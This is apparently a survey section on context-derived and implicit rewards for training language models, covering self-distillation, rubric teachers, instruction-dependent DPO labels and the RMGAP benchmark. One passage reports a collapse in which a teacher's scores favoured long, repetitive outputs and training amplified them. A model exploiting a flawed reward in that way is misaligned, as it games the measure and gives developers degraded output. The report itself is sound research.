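The full solution was best only for the smallest model. For the two larger models, the best short text beat it by 1.4 and 1.6 points. These differences are small and come from comparing the best saved versions of each model, but in repeated runs at both sizes, the framing and the category also did better than the full solution.

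The most surprising result is that giving the teacher only the problem's category, which averages 18 tokens, produced about as much improvement as giving it a full solution, which averages 657. Part of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to the added text. In every condition, the teacher used Qwen3's thinking format and the student did not. Testing a teacher in the thinking format with no added text would show how much the format contributes. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) also notes that other studies have found gains without solutions to the specific problem.

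Tian and colleagues found that the size of the shift in the teacher's predictions is a poor guide to how useful it is. The full solution changed the predictions most at every model size but didn't give the best results at 4B or 8B. Similarly, a developer who chooses an instruction because it changes the scores a lot might not choose the most useful one.

The content of the text does matter in some cases. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a 1.7B model from points partway through failed attempts. The teacher, given the reference solution, reached the correct answer from 77% of these points, while the student reached it from 37%. An empty reference gave 37% and an unrelated one 32%, so the mere presence of extra text did not cause the improvement. The answer alone gave 61%, and the reasoning without the answer gave 51%.

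The same work explains why a student can't always match such a teacher. If the teacher's prediction depends on hidden information, the best a student can do under the teacher-to-student divergence is to match the average prediction over everything that information might have been. Suppose the hidden answer is 7 for half of the problems that look alike to the student and 9 for the other half. The student will learn to give each answer half the time, and so become less certain. This problem shouldn't arise for a single principle that applies to every query, because its wording never varies. There is nothing to average over, and a sufficiently flexible student could match the teacher exactly.

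### Rubrics as the added text

A rubric lists what a good response to a particular query should contain, so it is more specific than a general principle but less specific than a worked solution. Developers usually have a judge model grade each response against the rubric. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) instead gives the rubric to a frozen teacher, so training needs no judge. The teacher is told to satisfy the rubric without mentioning it. Its reasoning may still refer to the criteria, and the student would then learn to refer to a rubric it can't see. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) also puts rubrics in the teacher's input, but learns a separate rubric for each question.

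A teacher may ignore the rubric it is given. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) checks for this before training. The teacher writes a response, a judge grades it, and the example stays in the training data only if the response covers every aspect of the rubric. The method therefore still needs a judge, but only once per example. The check is useful for any context-derived reward, since a model that ignores an instruction when writing is unlikely to use it well when scoring responses.

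Rubrics can also supplement an ordinary reward. *RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on groups of attempts at several kinds of task. In 62.9% of the groups, every attempt earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning had no better or worse attempt to learn from. A teacher given descriptions of desirable behaviour can still score every token in those groups. The environments supply the main reward.

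### When training on such a reward collapses

*RELAY* (2026) reports that several studies found early gains from self-distillation followed by decline. Its method combines a rubric teacher with rubric-based reinforcement learning, and drops the teacher once the student is barely getting closer to it. Robert and Qader (2026) review the problem for mathematics in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and describe it as a gradual narrowing of the reasoning paths a model can produce. They attribute it to which tokens receive the most weight, what the teacher sees, and how the teacher's influence changes over time. Their review includes no new experiments.

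A different failure can occur if the context is learned in training instead of written by the developer. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) replaces written text with learned vectors that summarise past successes. If training only reduces the gap between teacher and student, it can do so by making the vectors uninformative, because a teacher with no useful information makes the same predictions as the student. The method prevents this by requiring the teacher to give successful attempts a higher probability than the student does, and failed attempts a lower one. The context-derived reward then depends on recorded outcomes, just as the search for guidelines in Dr. SoW depended on labelled pairs.

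*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a collapse, although its teachers are separate models rather than the same model with added text. It treats the teacher's log-probability as a reward for the student's responses. In the run that failed, Qwen3 4B taught a 1.7B base model. Afterwards, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's own responses.

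The cause was visible before training, when the teacher's score was highest for the student's long, repetitive responses. Training made these responses more common. Leaving out responses that hit the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.08 points, with the teacher unchanged.

A model can therefore write well and still score another model's responses inaccurately. The test of the in-context assumption would not detect this, because it measures the success rate of the teacher's own answers. A better check of a context-derived reward would be how accurately it ranks the student's responses, including the long and repetitive ones.

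## Training on preferences that depend on the instruction

Most of the rewards discussed so far have the weakness that no preference label shows which response is better given the instruction. A developer can supply such labels by including the instruction in the training data and labelling the preferred response according to it. The DPO loss then applies directly to the instructed reward, which is no longer a by-product of training on plain queries.

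### One pair with two labels

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen after drinking?" and gets two accurate answers. One is a one-sentence warning, and the other explains the risk and the warning signs in three paragraphs. When the system prompt is "Answer in one sentence", 88% of people prefer the brief answer, but the same share prefer the detailed one when the prompt is "Explain your answer in full".

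If both models receive the system prompt, DPO treats the two cases as separate queries. The best margin in each case is the log-odds of the preference.

| Input to the models | Share who prefer the brief answer | Best margin, brief minus detailed | Loss at the best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query with "Answer in one sentence" | 88% | 2 | 0.37 |
| Query with "Explain your answer in full" | 12% | −2 | 0.37 |
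| Query alone, with the labels pooled | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

If the developer deletes the system prompts but keeps the labels, the same query has contradictory labels. They average out to a tie, and the loss stays where it was before training. If 70% of the examples had used the first prompt, 65% of the pooled labels would favour the brief answer, and the reward would slightly favour it too, whatever the user wanted. The deleted prompt becomes hidden context, like the unrecorded criteria of different annotators.

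The plain margin is the same under both system prompts, so it cancels when the identity for the instructed margin under one prompt is subtracted from the identity under the other. The difference of 4 between the two best margins must therefore come entirely from the instruction terms, so training has to change the prompts' effects by different amounts for the two answers. The plain margin remains undetermined because every training example includes a system prompt, and a developer who later drops the prompt has no guarantee that the reward is still meaningful.

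Reversed labels are also useful for testing. A reward that ignores the instruction ranks the two answers in the same order under both instructions, so its ranking accuracy is exactly 50%, whatever its other strengths or biases. An instruction that merely offsets a bias towards long responses therefore does not improve accuracy on reversed pairs.

*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) applies this idea to safety. Each pair consists of an original answer y₀ and a safety-revised answer y₁. One system prompt, s₀, asks for uncensored responses and the other, s₁, for safe ones. The method sets

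P(y₁ beats y₀ | x, s₁) = 1 − P(y₁ beats y₀ | x, s₀)

so each existing pair yields a second training example without a new label.

The equation holds only if the two prompts are exact opposites for that pair. Suppose the brief answer about ibuprofen also gave a dangerous dose. Most people would then prefer the detailed answer under both prompts, and a reversed label would teach the model to favour answers with errors when asked to be brief.

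*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) reduces this risk by creating a response for each instruction. It takes a rubric, for example on formality or creativity, generates responses aimed at two different scores, and condenses the rubric and each score into a short system prompt. Each response is labelled as preferred under its own prompt and rejected under the other. These labels are more plausible than simple reversals, but they are based on the scores the generating model was asked to aim for, which its responses may not match.

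### Principles that only the labeller sees

A written principle can also determine the labels without being in the input of the model being trained. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses principles this way in its reinforcement learning stage. A language model produces two responses to a query, and a labeller model chooses between them according to a written principle. The developers then train a preference model on these choices, giving it the query and the responses but not the principle.

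This is enough if the same principle applies to every comparison, because the labels for a query agree with each other. If the labeller applied "prefer the shorter answer" to some pairs and "prefer more detail" to others, the labels would conflict, as they do in the ibuprofen example, and a reward that does not take the principle as input could only average them.

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, use a labeller whose question depends on the type of query. (Their abbreviation stands for implicit preference optimization, which is unrelated to identity preference optimisation.) A language model receives a query, one response and a question, such as whether the code is correct and functional, and has to answer Yes or No. The response's score is

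P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

computed from the first token of the reply. In one example, two programs for Fibonacci numbers differ only by a faulty extra line. The correct program scores 0.67 and the faulty one 0.35.

To produce training data, the model writes four responses to each query. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and DPO then trains the model on these pairs. Garg and colleagues report that the resulting models perform about as well as models trained on labels from a state-of-the-art reward model.

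They also tested how much the question affects labelling accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on RewardBench pairs, first with the question for the right category and then with a mismatched one.

| Category | Matching question (%) | Mismatched question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.3 | 73.2 |
| Code | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| Mathematics | 56.2 | 21.5 |
| Safety | 93.2 | 57.9 |
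| Average | 77.7 | 58.4 |

The question makes a large difference for safety and mathematics but very little for code. The safety result makes sense, since the better response is often a refusal, and a question about correctness gives no reason to prefer a refusal.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. An accuracy of 21.5% is far below chance, so the mismatched question seems to have made the model favour the wrong solutions. With the matching question, Llama 3.2 3B scored 98.2%, but the larger Llama 3 8B scored only 55.0%. Mathematical ability can hardly explain that gap, and the models may be responding to the format of the answers instead.

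The category of a query is usually obvious from the query itself, so a reward trained on these labels loses little without the question as input. It would need the question only if the same query could appear with different questions.

### Asking for a particular quality score

Reward-augmented DPO does vary the instruction, by giving the model a target score between 1 and 10. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* because DPO ignores how good each response is. If GPT-4 scored two responses 9 and 8, DPO would still train the model away from the one that scored 8, although it is nearly as good as the other.

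Their solution is to train on every pair twice. For the pair above, one copy has a system prompt that asks for a response with a score of 9, and the first response wins. The other copy asks for a score of 8, and the second response wins. For a response of quality r(x, y) and a target g, the reward is

R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x, y))²

The reward is highest when the quality matches the target. Both the policy and the reference model receive the target, so the method fits the instructed reward, with the target as the instruction. After training, the developer always sets the target to 10.

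It is easy to work out how this reward would rank responses if training succeeded perfectly. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂,

R(x, y₁, g) − R(x, y₂, g) = (r₁ − r₂)(2g − r₁ − r₂)

With scores of 9 and 8, the difference is 1 when the target is 9, −1 when it is 8, and 3 when it is 10. No response scores above 10, so with a target of 10 the second factor is never negative, and the reward ranks responses in the same order as GPT-4's original scores. A plain reward fitted perfectly to those scores would give the same ranking, so any benefit of the target must come from making imperfect training work better.

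Zhang and colleagues also prove that the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training pairs. The theorem covers a version of the method whose loss has an extra term rewarding the policy for giving high probability to a supervised model's responses. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^B)², where B is the range of the reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reward ranges from −81 to 0 and the factor exceeds 10⁷⁰, so the bound is too loose to be useful for real data sets.

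The experiments are more informative. They all used UltraFeedback for training. Each cell in the next table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score, followed by the Arena-Hard score.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Reward-augmented DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 / 17.0 | 18.8 / 17.6 | 26.0 / 18.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20.9 / 24.3 | 21.5 / 21.9 | 31.2 / 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 / 26.9 | 28.7 / 33.0 | 31.2 / 34.4 |
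| Gemma 2 9B | 49.2 / 42.8 | 50.7 / 35.8 | 59.3 / 43.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, already trained on UltraFeedback | 55.6 / 47.6 | 52.8 / 40.4 | 61.0 / 49.0 |

Reward-augmented DPO beat ordinary DPO in every comparison. The baseline was weak, though, since ordinary DPO lowered the Arena-Hard scores of three of the five models.

The larger number of training examples doesn't explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues used only half of the original pairs, which gave them as many examples as ordinary DPO, the AlpacaEval scores were still higher than with ordinary DPO on all the data, at 29.6 for Qwen2 and 53.1 for Gemma 2.

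### What the target adds

Asking for a 10 might improve a model's answers even without special training. The next comparison, which uses Qwen2 7B, separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training.

| Training | Target in the prompt at test time | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 21.5 |
| DPO | 10 | 24.4 |
| Reward-augmented DPO | 10 | 31.2 |
| Reward-augmented DPO | 8 | 28.7 |
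| Reward-augmented DPO | 6 | 25.6 |

The prompt alone adds 3.0 points, and training with target scores adds another 6.7. Results get worse as the target score falls, so the model has learned roughly how the target scores correspond to quality. Self-refined DPO requested 100 out of 100 from a model that had no such training.

Another experiment separates the effect of the target from that of the reversed labels. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each query, and a reward model ranked them. One version of the training data left out the copies in which the lower-scoring response is marked as preferred, so every example had a target but none had a reversed label. The scores are again from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

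| Source of the ranking | DPO | Targets without reversed labels | Targets with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | 41.8 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 42.3 | 48.7 | Not reported |

With the weaker ranking model, reversed labels account for slightly more than half of the gain. This fits the original motivation, because a weak model often rejects good responses. With the stronger ranking model, targets added 6.4 points without any reversed labels. Written text may therefore help DPO even when it never changes which response is preferred, although some of the 6.4 points may come from asking for a 10 at test time.

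These benchmarks all judge the model's text. Zhang and colleagues used an implicit reward in one experiment, to supply target scores. They trained Qwen2 with ordinary DPO, computed its plain implicit reward for each response in UltraFeedback, and trained the original model again with these rewards in place of GPT-4's scores. The new model scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 31.2 and 30.1 for the model trained with GPT-4's scores. The plain implicit reward was therefore about as useful as GPT-4's scores for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues did not test how accurately the instructed reward ranks responses under different targets.

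### System messages for different users

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used instructions far more varied than a number from 1 to 10. They took about 66,000 queries from existing data sets and had GPT-4 Turbo invent three sets of values for each, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message and wrote a response to match. For a question about comparing two strings in Python, one system message specifies a mentor who presents several solutions to an audience that knows the basics.

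Each preference pair uses one of a query's three system messages. The preferred response is the one written for that message, and the rejected response is one written for either of the other two. The rejected response isn't necessarily poor, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote it for a user with different values.

Each query supplies only one pair, so the same two responses never appear with opposite labels. A model could therefore memorise the winner of each pair without using the system message. A general shortcut such as "longer is better" would be harder to learn. If the system message is chosen at random from the three, the preferred and rejected responses come from the same pool and have the same average length.

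The test set has 921 combinations of a query and a system message that did not appear in training. GPT-4 Turbo graded the responses from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each combination.

| Model | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on a third of the new responses | 4.14 |
| The same fine-tuned model after DPO | 4.24 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on all the new responses | 4.17 |

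DPO raised the grade by 0.10 on unseen messages. This modest gain is evidence that training on some written preferences can help a model with others. Human judges rated the model fine-tuned on all the responses, without DPO, at least as good as GPT-4 in 66.4% of comparisons.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the system messages contributed by fine-tuning without DPO. With ordinary helpful responses, the grade was 3.88 without a system message and 3.87 with the same standard message every time, so the standard message did not help. With the tailored responses, the grade was 4.01 without the messages and 4.17 with them. Slightly less than half of the improvement from 3.88 to 4.17 therefore came from the responses themselves.

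The grades only roughly measure how well a model follows a system message. When Lee and colleagues removed the system messages at test time, their model's grade dropped only slightly, even though its input no longer described the user's values. Much of the grade must therefore reflect general quality.

They also trained an explicit reward model on the preference pairs. Selecting the response it scored highest out of 64 raised the DPO-trained model's grade from 4.24 to 4.31. They did not try selecting responses with the DPO-trained model's own implicit reward, which would have tested that reward directly.

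### Measuring the implicit reward

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) directly measure whether a reward adapts to preferences expressed in the query, using a benchmark of 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. They tested existing DPO-trained models and did not train any on instruction-dependent labels.

Each item begins with a query from an existing data set, such as a request to define armed robbery. Language models write four responses in different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels for each, and any two styles must differ by at least 8 levels in total. A model then compares the responses and writes a new query for each, designed to make that response the best choice. In the armed robbery example, one new query comes from someone preparing legal documents who needs a precise definition, and another from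 someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each new query also has two paraphrases, so an item contains 12 queries and 4 responses.

The query and the instruction form a single text here, but the design offers the same protection as reversed labels. Each response wins for three of the queries and loses for the other nine, so a reward that ignored the differences between queries would rank exactly 50% of the pairs correctly and choose the best of the four responses exactly 25% of the time.

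For DPO-trained models, Zhou and Li use the log-ratio with the full query in both the policy and the reference model, which is the instructed reward without the factor β. The table compares the two DPO models they tested with some of the other rewards.

| Reward | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (explicit) | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, probability of "Yes" | 66.8 | 43.8 |
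| Tulu 3 8B reward model (explicit) | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, weighted log-probability | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO (implicit) | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta (implicit) | 54.5 | 29.9 |

Both implicit rewards respond only weakly to the stated preference. The explicit Tulu model is 12.7 points above chance, compared with 5.4 for the implicit Tulu model, which has the same backbone. The two models may have been trained on different preference pairs, so the difference may not be due to DPO alone.

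The implicit rewards look better on consistency, which is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a query produce the same ranking. They scored 56% and 59%, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. But a reward that ignored the query would score 100%, so high consistency combined with low accuracy may partly reflect insensitivity to the query.

The fourth row of the table suggests a reason for the low accuracy. Its score is the log-probability that an ordinary instruction-tuned model gives to the response, without subtracting a reference model's log-probability. Each token counts 7% less than the one before, so the opening of the response largely determines the score. This score is at least 5.9 points more accurate than both implicit rewards, so subtracting the reference model's log-probability may discard much of the information about which response suits the query. This evidence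 is only suggestive, because the scores come from different models and add up the tokens differently. Scoring the same responses by the Tulu policy's log-probability alone would be a better test.

A bias towards long responses would also pull the accuracy of the implicit rewards towards 50%. The average response has 528 tokens at the tersest level and 1,117 at the most verbose, and a DPO score sums over every token in the response. Adding a length penalty like the one Chen and colleagues used would show how much this bias lowers accuracy.

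Zhou and Li built the preferences in the benchmark rather than collecting them from users. Language models wrote the queries and responses and did most of the checking, and people inspected a random 20% of the items. The results therefore concern how well a reward matches a style to a described situation when the text is in English and correctness is not in question.

A developer could also use the benchmark to test whether instruction-dependent labels improve the implicit reward or only a model's text. Lee and colleagues have released their models and training data, so the developer could compute the log-ratio between their DPO-trained model and the fine-tuned model it started from, and compare its accuracy with Tulu 3's 55%.
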